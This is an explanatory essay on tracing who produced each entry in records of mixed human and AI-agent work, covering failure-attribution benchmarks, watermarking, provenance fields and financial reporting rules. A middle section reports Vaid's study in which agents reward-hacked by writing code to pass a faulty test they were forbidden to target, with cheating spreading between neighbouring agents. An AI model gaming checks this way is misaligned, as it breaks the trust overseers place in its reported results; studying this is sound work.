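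A benchmark still has to label such runs, and by convention the label goes on the point where the agent gave up. On the sets of runs where these failures dominate, a rule that always named the last step, without reading the run, was right 67% to 96% of the time. When Naagarajan and Streif counted only the failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the rule did little better than chance.

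### What the higher scores of 2026 measure

Attribution has improved a great deal since the first Who&When results. Deng and colleagues' method maps which steps used the output of earlier ones and traces suspicious steps back to their sources. It then asks a model whether a correct action at each point would have made the task succeed. With GLM-5.2, it identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When cases and the right step in 52.7%.

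Most of the gain in finding the right step came from the method, not the newer model. The newer model named the right step only 17.9% of the time when it received the whole log at once. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used a similar tracing approach with GPT-4o, which the 2025 study also used, and found the right step in 50.0% of the short logs and 32.8% of the long ones.

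Deng and colleagues' method also came within three steps of the right step in 71.7% of cases. That margin is generous, because most of the logs have at most ten steps and three either way can cover seven of them. When the model was given the whole log at once, it came within three steps in 68.5% of cases.

Methods score much higher on errors that researchers planted. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the designers of Who&When Pro, a successor to the first test, built 12,326 failures by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. This makes the labels much more certain. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly simple program to compare the words and character strings in each entry. It found the exact step in 90.9% of the 6,257 text failures, but the same approach found it in 27.1% of 218 failures that arose naturally.

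Part of the gap is probably due to traces left by planting the errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one part of Who&When Pro, no reasoning appears after the planted error. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning finds the error there 99.7% of the time, using a clue that a company's logs would not contain.

Mistakes in long natural runs remain hard to locate. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on software-engineering runs. The models found the exact first mistake in 7.2% to 26.8% of the runs, and were much better at noticing that a run had gone wrong than at finding where. Newer models may do better, but providers often hide their models' reasoning. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) points out that any result then applies only to the part of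 the run that others can observe.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) avoids disputed labels. It uses a simulation of an online shop's back office that can be returned to any earlier state. A model studies a failed run, chooses one step and proposes a different action. Canale and Soulis restore the state before that step, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. They then subtract the success rate the agent gets by repeating its original action, since it might have recovered anyway. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points across 62 failures, though its lead over the others was too small to be reliable.

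This shows that a model can often find a point where one action would rescue the task. That point may come after the original mistake, so it may not be the step a reviewer would blame. The method also needs a system that can be restored to an earlier state. The shipment company could not repeat its June query in July unless it had kept a copy of the June database.

If a company has complete logs, automatic attribution can save a reviewer some of the first reading by suggesting where to start. It can also find patterns across failures. In the Magentic-One logs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, though they were usually wrong about the step. Automatic attribution can't recover a prompt that nobody logged, and an accuracy of about 50% is too low for blaming anyone in a single case.

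### Recognising a producer by its style

If the names are missing, a reviewer might try to identify the producer from the text. Language models produce text with typical patterns, such as how they name variables or how often they write comments, and a classifier can learn these from examples. Albu and colleagues, who built Tracybot, cite a study by Bisztray and colleagues that attributed code to a particular model with up to 97.56% accuracy.

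That figure is for a narrow task in which AI wrote all the code and the classifier only had to choose between two closely related OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With five models to choose from, its accuracy was about 95%. These good results show that even similar models have detectable coding habits, but most of the conditions that made the task easy are missing from a real project.

First, each sample had one producer. Albu and colleagues note that existing detectors struggle with code that a person and a model wrote together, because the two styles mix. Suppose an agent writes a function containing the line `parts = boxes * 10`, and a person mistakenly deletes the zero. The rest of the function still reads like the model's work, so even a perfect classifier would credit the model with the whole function, including the person's mistake.

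The classifier also had examples from every model it might encounter. A classifier limited to five models will attribute code to one of them even if a sixth wrote it. Its designers can add a "none of these" answer, but they must then decide how unfamiliar a sample has to be to get that answer. Developers release new models every few months, so a classifier trained in 2025 would need frequent retraining to stay useful.

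A classifier with 97.56% accuracy would mislabel about 450 of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3, even if every commit were as clean as the laboratory samples.

The largest limitation is that style identifies a model at best. In the shipment example, the agent and the subagent may run on the same model, in which case E4 and E5 would have the same style. E4 is also only two words long. A classifier could not identify the instructing person or the approver, since neither affects the model's style.

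Writing style can replace a missing author label for long, unedited text if the reviewer knows which models people were using and needs only a probable answer. For example, it could help estimate what share of a large archive came from one model. Style is too weak as evidence to attribute a single short or edited entry.

### Marking text as the model writes it

A more reliable method is to mark the text as the model generates it. In a design Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to sort the vocabulary into a favoured list and an ordinary list, then nudges the model towards favoured words. Readers don't notice because the lists change with every word. Someone with the key can recreate the lists and count how many favoured words the text contains.

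If the favoured list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, unmarked text of T words should contain about γT favoured words. The test measures how far the actual count, G, exceeds this:

```text
z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))
```

Suppose half the vocabulary is on the favoured list and a 200-word passage contains 130 favoured words. Chance would produce about 100, so z is 30/√50, or 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high less than once in 10,000 times. (In practice the count uses tokens, which are often parts of words.)

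A company could give each of its agents a different watermark key and test a finished report against all of them. If an agent copied a subagent's paragraph word for word, the paragraph would keep the subagent's watermark, and a reviewer could trace it to the subagent even if nobody had kept the subagent's transcript.

Editing weakens the mark. If a person replaces half of the 200 words, the remaining 100 should contain about 65 favoured words and the 100 new ones about 50. The total of 115 gives a z of 2.1, which unmarked text would reach about one time in 50. The real result would be weaker, because each replaced word also changes the list for the word after it. An agent that paraphrased the paragraph would remove the first mark and add its own.

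Short entries cannot hold a reliable mark. If "1,240 parts" counts as five tokens and all five are on the favoured list, the odds of that happening by chance are still 1 in 32. Code is also difficult to mark because a line such as `parts = boxes * 10` leaves the model few alternatives, and nudging it towards a different symbol could break the program.

Whoever runs the model has to insert the watermark, because it depends on how the software picks each word. A company that rents its models would need the provider to do this and to issue a separate key for each agent. Even a strong watermark would then show only which key the software had used. On a long passage, it could replace a lost producer field, but not the record of who asked for the passage or why.

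### Asking people what they wrote

When the record is missing, the obvious way to work out authorship is to ask the people who did the work. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how well 184 people could answer. Each participant came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote one sentence about every idea. They worked alone on half of the ideas and half of the sentences. For the rest, they used a chatbot and could enter only text copied from it.

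About a week later, the participants reread their 40 sentences, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer.

| Idea came from | Sentence came from | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
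|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People remembered authorship best when they had done everything themselves, and worst when they had put the chatbot's ideas into their own words. They identified the source of these ideas correctly only 37.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. They credited themselves with most of them, probably because writing the sentence made the idea seem like their own.

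The analyst in the shipment example was in this position after rewording the agent's figure in E6. If the company asked in July where "about 1,200 parts" came from, the analyst might honestly say they had worked it out themselves.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. For ideas in the two mixed conditions, they were about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. They overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences, and they claimed to have worked on about a quarter of the sentences they had never seen.

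The experiment differs from office work in ways that could matter. Participants produced 40 unrelated ideas in little more than an hour, and someone who had spent a week on one report might remember it better. But every idea and sentence in the experiment had a single source, whereas people at work may go back and forth with a model many times over one paragraph. Zindulka and colleagues did not test this kind of back-and-forth, which seems unlikely to make remembering easier.

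Asking people afterwards who wrote what works reasonably well when one person did the whole job alone, and the person who gave an instruction may be the only source for what they meant by it. Asking can't replace a record of mixed work, even if everybody answers honestly. Some people also have reasons not to answer honestly, as the kernel developers found with their AI label.

### Measuring influence when every producer is known

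Zindulka and colleagues could mark these answers right or wrong only because their software had logged which text came from the chatbot. Vaid (2026) had a similar advantage with agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by cheating. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test, and forbade them to write code aimed at particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

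In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem over five rounds and received the code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code. To identify the other cheats, Vaid used a program to flag suspicious submissions and language models to check them, without giving the models the experimental condition.

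Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. To calculate this, Vaid needed to know who had submitted each piece of code, in which round, and whose code that agent had received. Without the names, Vaid could still have seen from the logs that cheating on the first problem rose from 11% of agents to 30% in three rounds where the honest agents gave no warnings, but not whether it spread between neighbours or started separately across the network.

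Comparing the text would probably not have supplied the missing information. In an earlier experiment, every agent that cheated after being shown a cheat wrote its own code, so a reviewer would have had no copied passages to match.

Knowing who produced each entry isn't enough to establish why an agent cheated either. Neighbouring agents faced the same faulty test, so some might have cheated without any influence. Vaid's stronger evidence comes from smaller experiments that changed only one feature of the shared record. When the record labelled a teammate's cheat as accepted, 96% of agents cheated too. The rate was 68% when the record also included a line about an audit that had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate.

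Vaid also varied the stated author of a cheat. All 84 agents cheated when the record attributed the cheat to a teammate, compared with 72 of 84 when it attributed the identical cheat to the agent's own earlier attempt. The name on an entry can therefore affect what later agents do, though in another experiment, adding a teammate's name to an anonymous piece of code made no difference. Labels that a company adds for its reviewers may also reach its agents and influence them.

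The result does not give a rate for AI agents in general, because the networks all ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment with an accepted cheat in the record, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If a team used both models and its log recorded only the agents' names, a reviewer could find out which agents had cheated but not that they ran on the same model.

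## What each entry would have to carry

Records of ordinary work rarely show who produced each entry, when, and from what inputs as fully as the logs from Vaid's experiment did. They also differ in how finely they divide the work and in who fills in the names.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Size of an entry | Who supplies the attribution | What it names | What a reviewer uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
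| Drug laboratory | One action on one result | The laboratory's software, and the signer for approvals | Person, instrument, time, old and new values, meaning of the signature | Deciding whether to trust a result |
| Police report in California | The whole report, plus a first draft | The officer and the drafting software | Officer, program, recording | Questioning the officer's account |
| Linux kernel | One commit | The contributor | Author, people who signed off and, for a time, the AI tool | Deciding how closely to read a patch |
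| Code attribution | A range of lines | A program on the developer's computer | Person or AI, sometimes the model and session | Finding where a faulty line came from |
| Agent transcript | One message or tool result | The harness | Role, agent, model, time, previous entry | Reconstructing a session |
| Agent using an account | One request | The system that receives it | The account, sometimes also the agent | Finding out who did something |
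| Authorship experiments | A step, a sentence or a text | A later analyst | The likely agent, step or author | Deciding where to look first |

A sensible entry covers what one producer did in one go. A reviewer can't trace a mistake to anything smaller than an entry, so a single label on a commit could not separate a developer's twelve-line fix from an agent's tests. Dividing the work further doesn't help. If an agent writes eleven lines in one edit, they all have the same producer, instructions and time, so one entry can cover them until somebody changes a line.

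Who supplies the attribution matters at least as much. Software can log the actions it carries out without anybody having to remember to, which is why a laboratory's audit trail is more complete than the kernel's labels were. But only the analyst who moved the end of a peak can explain why, and a judgment that the move was wrong has to come from somebody looking back.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, sorts the links in a record in much the same way. The system may log a link while it runs, a person or model may infer it afterwards, or an agent may declare it, for example by citing a source. The survey rates declared links as the weakest, because a model can cite a passage that doesn't support its claim or that it never used. Since one record will mix all three kinds, each entry should show whether its attribution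 was logged, inferred or declared.

### Nine fields

For E4, the subagent's report of "1,240 parts" in the shipment example, an entry that met the needs of all seven cases might look like this:

```json
{
  "entry": "E4",
  "producer": { "name": "subagent-9f31", "kind": "subagent" },
  "configuration": "sha256:7c2e...",
  "prompted_by": "E2",
  "instructing_person": "analyst@example.com",
  "times": {
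    "produced": "2026-06-02T09:14:11Z",
    "recorded": "2026-06-02T09:14:11Z"
  },
  "change": { "old": "", "new": "1,240 parts" },
  "relied_on": ["E3"],
  "approval": null,
  "established": {
    "relied_on": "inferred",
    "other_fields": "logged"
  }
}
```

Each entry needs a separate field for the kind of producer (person, AI agent, subagent or tool), because a name such as "subagent-9f31" or "crabby-rathbun" may mean nothing to an outsider, and a transcript's "user" role covers both people and programs. The configuration identifies the version of the producer, as "version 7" did for the laboratory's old software.

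The "prompted_by" and "relied_on" links would have to be separate because they can point to different entries. The agent wrote E5 in response to the analyst's question in E1 but took the figure from E4. With a single link, a reviewer could trace E5 to the request or the evidence, but not both.

The two times will usually match when a harness writes the entry, but they will differ when somebody types up a note an hour after the event. The old and new text in the "change" field comes from the laboratory's audit trail, which keeps the failing result beside the passing one.

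An approval should name the approver, the exact version they approved and what they meant by approving it. E4 has no approval. The entry also doesn't name an answerable person, because the company's rules determine who that is. Those rules can use the instructing person and the approver as inputs.

In the last field, "relied_on" is "inferred" because the harness can log that E3 was in the subagent's context when it generated E4, but not that the 1,240 in E4 came from E3. That inference is very safe here, since the subagent had no other figure to use.

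### The eight entries

The table gives the main fields for the whole record. The configurations are shortened hashes, and the times are UTC on 2 June.

| Entry | Time | Producer and kind | Configuration | Prompted by | Instructing person | Relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: question | 09:13:40 | Analyst, person | None | None | Analyst | None |
| E2: hand-off | 09:13:52 | Report agent, agent | a41f | E1 | Analyst | E1 |
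| E3: "1240" | 09:14:07 | Query tool, tool | d093 | E2 | Analyst | Warehouse database |
| E4: "1,240 parts" | 09:14:11 | Subagent 9f31, subagent | 7c2e | E2 | Analyst | E3 |
| E5: draft | 09:14:30 | Report agent, agent | a41f | E1 | Analyst | E4 |
| E6: rounding | 09:40:05 | Analyst, person | None | None | Analyst | E5 |
| E7: formatting | 09:40:06 | Formatting tool, tool | 58b6 | E6 | Administrator who set up the tool | E6 |
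| E8: approval | 14:20:00 | Manager, person | None | None | Manager | E7 |

A full log would have one more entry between E2 and E3, the subagent's call to the query tool. The wording of that call could matter, for instance if the subagent had asked for the wrong column.

In July, a reviewer starts from "about 1,200 parts" in the approved report. The approval in E8 covers the file as E7 left it and means "release, figures not checked". In E7, the old and new text differ only in spacing. In E6, the old text is "1,240 parts", so the analyst changed the number and kept the unit. In E5, the agent copied that phrase from E4. E4 relied on E3, which reads "1240" with no unit, so the word "parts" entered the record at E4.

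The reviewer can now look for the reason. E2 reads "number of parts shipped in May", so the agent passed on the question accurately. Configuration d093 includes the query tool's description, which gives the column's unit as boxes of ten. Configuration 7c2e contains the subagent's instructions, which don't mention boxes. The subagent had a number without a unit and a question about parts, so it took the unit from the question.

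The company can check this explanation without the June database by rerunning the subagent on the stored text of E2 and E3, with a sentence about boxes added to its instructions. The reviewer's conclusion should then go into the record as a new entry, E9, with the reviewer as producer and "inferred" as the way of establishing it, because editing E4 would destroy the evidence.

### Taking the fields away

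Each field earns its place only if a reviewer would miss it. The table removes one at a time and leaves the other eight.

| Missing field | Question that the reviewer can no longer answer |
|---|---|
| Producer and kind | Did the subagent or the report agent first write "parts"? |
| Configuration | Did the subagent's instructions mention boxes of ten? |
| Prompted by | Did E4 answer the analyst's own question or a reworded one? |
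| Instructing person | For whom did the tool query the database, and who set up the formatting tool? |
| Times | Did the manager approve the file before or after its last change? |
| What changed | Did the analyst introduce "parts" or only round the number? |
| Relied on | Are the figures in E4, E5 and E6 three findings or one finding repeated? |
| Approval and its meaning | Did the manager vouch for the figure or only release the report? |
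| How established | Did the harness log the link from E4 to E3, or did a model merely assert it? |

Some fields are easier to reconstruct than others. Without times, a reviewer could still put most of the entries in order by following the links. Without the producer's kind, a reviewer could usually tell from the presence of a configuration that a program was involved. "Relied on" is much harder to reconstruct once the context has gone, and the seven cases record it least well. The laboratory's software links a result to its raw data, but most agent harnesses log only the order of entries. Wang and colleagues leave time order out of their list of relations because one step may follow another without depending on it.

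### Storing each configuration once

Suppose a session has 500 entries and its configuration comes to 40 kilobytes, counting the model version, standing instructions, tool descriptions, harness version and settings. Copying the configuration into every entry would take 20 megabytes. If the harness instead stores the text once and puts only its 64-character hash in each entry, the total is about 72 kilobytes, with 40 for the text and 32 for the hashes.

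Once the reviewer has found the fault in 7c2e, they can also search for that hash to find every other report that the same instructions may have spoiled. Kernel developers wanted to run a similar search for patches from one tool, but their labels were too incomplete.

It helps to store the parts separately and make the configuration a short list of their hashes. Then a change to one sentence of the prompt doesn't create a second copy of all the tool descriptions, and a reviewer can tell which part changed. The stored text must be kept for as long as the entries that refer to it.

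A company that rents its model can't hash the model itself, so it has to record the exact version name that the provider returns, not an alias such as "opus".

### A precedent from financial markets

Investment firms in the European Union have had to attribute decisions to people or software since January 2018. When a firm trades, it sends its national regulator a transaction report under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017). Regulators use these reports to look for market abuse. The rule requires attribution because the persons or computer algorithms that make investment decisions may be responsible for that abuse, according to the regulation's preamble.

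When a firm trades for itself or has authority to decide on a client's behalf, Article 8 requires the report to identify the person or algorithm within the firm that decided to buy or sell. Article 9 requires the report to identify separately who or what decided how to carry out the trade, for example by choosing the exchange. The two fields may name different parties.

A person appears under a national identifier. The firm gives each algorithm a designation, which must be unique for each "set of code or trading strategy", stay the same whenever the firm refers to that algorithm or version, and be unique over time, so the firm can't reuse a retired program's designation for a new one. It is less clear whether a rewritten prompt makes a new algorithm, because a prompt is hardly code but could well be part of a trading strategy.

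Several parties, whether people or algorithms, often share in executing a trade. The firm must report the one with primary responsibility, chosen by criteria it set beforehand. This stops a firm from deciding after a bad trade that the algorithm was to blame, but the firm can still adopt self-serving criteria, and the report leaves out everyone but the chosen party.

Article 8 has a similar rule for investment decisions, but it covers only decisions by more than one person. If an agent picks a share and a trader agrees, the article doesn't say which of them to report. The drafters seem to have pictured an algorithm that decides alone. A firm would presumably extend its criteria for execution to such cases.

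The regulation also lets a firm that passes an order to another firm leave the reporting to that firm, but only if it passes on certain details, including the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. Otherwise the first firm has to file its own report. Under an equivalent rule for subagents, the parent could not accept a result that came without its source and producer.

These provisions have lasted. The legal database Better Regulation lists no known changes to Article 8 since January 2018 (*Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*). In June 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) finished consulting on amendments to the regulation and decided to propose none, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025). A 2025 EU regulation applies the same approach to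 crypto-asset firms' records (Springlex, 2025).

A larger reform may follow. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) recommends a single system in which firms report each trade once, and leaves the contents of the new forms to be decided later. In the meantime, it lists optional fields that national regulators should stop pursuing, which do not include the person-or-algorithm fields.

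The UK kept the EU rules when it left and is now replacing them. *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026), by the FCA, the country's financial regulator, cuts the number of fields from 65 to 52, starting in April 2028. Firms must still identify algorithms. However, a UK firm that hands over the reporting to another will no longer have to tell it which person or algorithm was behind its own decision.

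### Linking single claims

Transaction reports have an advantage over the shipment report because each covers a single trade. An agent may write a report with forty figures in one go. If its entry has one "relied on" list with thirty sources, a reviewer still has to work out which source supports "1,240 parts". The entry should therefore link each claim to its sources.

Wang and colleagues also treat whether a text derives from a source and whether the source supports it as separate questions. The 1,240 in E4 derives from E3, but E3 supports only "1,240 boxes", not "1,240 parts". Wang and colleagues use the term "attributable hallucination" for a claim that has a traceable source but isn't supported by it. A reviewer who saw only that E4 had a link to the database could easily take the link as proof.

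Software can't log whether a source supports a claim, however detailed the log, because that is always a judgement about meaning. Wang and colleagues therefore advise logging each step and building in a way to replay steps, rather than spending the budget on recording every token. They would have people or models judge support against a fixed standard, and would report how often the judges agree. For the shipment company, this would mean checking the links behind the few figures that readers will act on.

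This advice is reasonable but has not been tested as a whole. Wang and colleagues catalogued no benchmark that covers the complete chain from source to final action, and they chose and rated the works themselves, without an independent second rater.

### Turning a record into shares of responsibility

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to go further and calculate each party's share of responsibility. In simplified form, their proposal is:

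```text
contribution(p) = Pr(harm | the run as it happened)
                − Pr(harm | the run with p's decisions neutralised)

share(p) is proportional to contribution(p) × foreseeable(p)

sum of all shares + institution's share = 1
```

The first line compares the chance of harm in the actual run with the chance without the effect of party p's decisions. The second accounts for knowledge, with "Foreseeable" set to 1 if a reasonably informed person in p's role should have anticipated the harm and 0 if not. This standard would not have excused Purolea, the drug maker that blamed its AI agent for never mentioning a legal requirement. The remainder goes to the institution that could have closed the gap through standards or monitoring.

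Suppose the shipment company reruns its process many times and gets a wrong report 90% of the time. These figures are invented.

| Decision undone | Wrong reports afterwards | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The query tool's owners left out the unit | 10% | 0.8 |
| The authors of the subagent's instructions left out boxes of ten | 30% | 0.6 |
| The manager approved without checking | 70% | 0.2 |

The contributions add up to 1.6 because two of the changes would each have prevented most of the same errors. Hu and colleagues' second rule uses only the proportions of the contributions. If all three parties could have foreseen the harm and the institution takes no share, the tool's owners get 50%, the authors 37.5% and the manager 12.5%.

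Now suppose the tool's owners built it for warehouse staff, who all know that it counts boxes, and could not have foreseen that an agent would use it. Their share drops to zero, the authors' rises to 75% and the manager's to 25%. Half of the responsibility therefore depends on a yes-or-no judgement, not recorded in any log, about whether the owners could have foreseen this use.

The formula doesn't fix the institution's share either. The company could take none of the responsibility or 90% of it, and divide the rest in the same proportions, without breaking any of the rules. The final equation has two unknowns, though Hu and colleagues treat it as settling the shares.

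Their experiment tests only a small part of this. They trained monitors to read an agent's unfinished run and estimate whether it was about to fail, using tasks such as browsing websites and serving customers. The monitors did far better than chance, and one version sorted runs into states that a person can read. These estimates are useful for stopping a run early, but they don't show how the risk would change without a particular party. In one example, the researchers blame a badly aimed search on the developer, who had failed to set limits on searching. They argue for this conclusion but did not test it by changing the developer's work and rerunning the task. Canale and Soulis came closer to measuring a contribution when they replaced one action and let the agent continue.

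### Cost, secrecy, surveillance and forgery

By the regulator's estimate, transaction reporting costs the UK industry £493 million a year, and the reform should reduce this to about £385 million (FCA, 2026). These figures cover whole reports, not just the two fields about decisions, but they suggest that record-keeping on this scale could be expensive, particularly for small companies.

Hu and colleagues respond to the objection about overhead by arguing that a lack of trust holds agents back more than a lack of speed, and they cite research on public acceptance of self-driving cars. This may be true of hospitals or banks, but it is a weak argument for adding nine fields to an internal note that nobody will dispute.

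A harness can fill in most of the fields automatically, and a company can drop those that nobody uses. The FCA (2026) is removing five indicator fields partly because firms filled them in badly and nobody used the data consistently. The kernel developers similarly complained about labels without a clear purpose. Noise is less of a problem if the reviewer follows links from a doubtful claim, as in the shipment example, instead of reading the log from the top. E7 is noise in that search, but the reviewer can rule it out in a few seconds.

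Prompts may contain trade secrets. Transaction reports avoid a similar problem by giving the regulator an algorithm's designation instead of its code. An entry could likewise carry a hash of the configuration, while the company keeps the text and produces it for an auditor or a court. This protection is limited, because anyone with a copy of a suspected prompt can hash it and check for a match. Auditors would also need access to the text, because a hash doesn't show what the prompt said.

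The same fields could help employers monitor their staff. A manager could use the times to measure how long an analyst took over each paragraph, or count the figures they mistyped. The new UK rules suggest a compromise. UK exchanges have had to collect personal details of the people who make trading decisions at foreign firms. The FCA found that this may discourage such firms from taking part, and that exchanges often get the details wrong because they don't supervise these people. From 2028 exchanges will instead enter the code "NPEX", which means that a person decided and the exchange need not identify them. If the regulator needs the name, it will ask the firm or a foreign authority. Algorithms must still have their own designation.

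A company could likewise show its reviewers only a pseudonym for the analyst. Approvals create a conflict, though, because a record that a manager approved sixty reports in ten minutes is surveillance of that manager and also the best evidence that the approvals meant little.

People can forge fields, and models can invent them. Signatures and hash chains make later changes easier to detect, but they don't prevent an entry from being false when it is first written. Wang and colleagues found no description of such protection in the tracing systems they reviewed. The simplest defence is to have the harness write whatever fields it can and mark the rest as declared.

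A second record kept by somebody else is stronger. The EU regulation requires firms to regularly compare their trading records with samples of the reports that regulators hold. The shipment company could similarly compare its harness's log with the database's log of queries. If the harness's log had an entry for E3 and the database's log had no matching query, one of them would be wrong.

### Cause and blame

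Even if all these fields are complete and true, the reviewer still has to decide whom to blame, and the record may make the wrong person an easy target. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, while the system and its makers escape blame. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

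The manager in E8 could easily become one. The approval is the last decision a person made, it is recorded with a name and a time, and it covers the whole report. A careful approval field makes the manager easier to find than the people who wrote the subagent's instructions months earlier.

The other fields can also protect the manager. E8 relied on E7, the finished file, which didn't mention boxes or link to the query. If the record shows what was on the screen, the manager can point out that nothing there could have revealed the mistake. The company would then have to explain why it asked for an approval that couldn't catch this kind of error. A manager who had the query result open and didn't look at it would have a much weaker defence.

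When several people contribute to an error, it can also seem that nobody is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government decisions to which many officials contribute. Here the tool's owners left out a unit, the people who wrote the instructions left out a sentence and the manager didn't check. Each can truthfully say that the error also required someone else's omission. The nine fields list these contributions, and Hu and colleagues' formula could weigh them if the company could afford the reruns, but neither shows which of the three had a duty to prevent the error.

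Responsibility for an error depends on the rule adopted, and different rules can fit the same record. Under the FCA's (2026) new rules, a firm that supplies information for another firm's report answers for its accuracy and completeness, and the firm that relied on it does not. If the shipment company adopted this rule, the query tool's owners would answer for the missing unit. But the FCA makes an exception where the receiving firm's own action caused the error, which might apply here because the subagent added the word "parts". The company could reasonably decide either way, or make the analyst responsible for everything agents do at the analyst's request. Like the investment firms, it would have to choose a rule before it knew whose mistake the rule would apply to.
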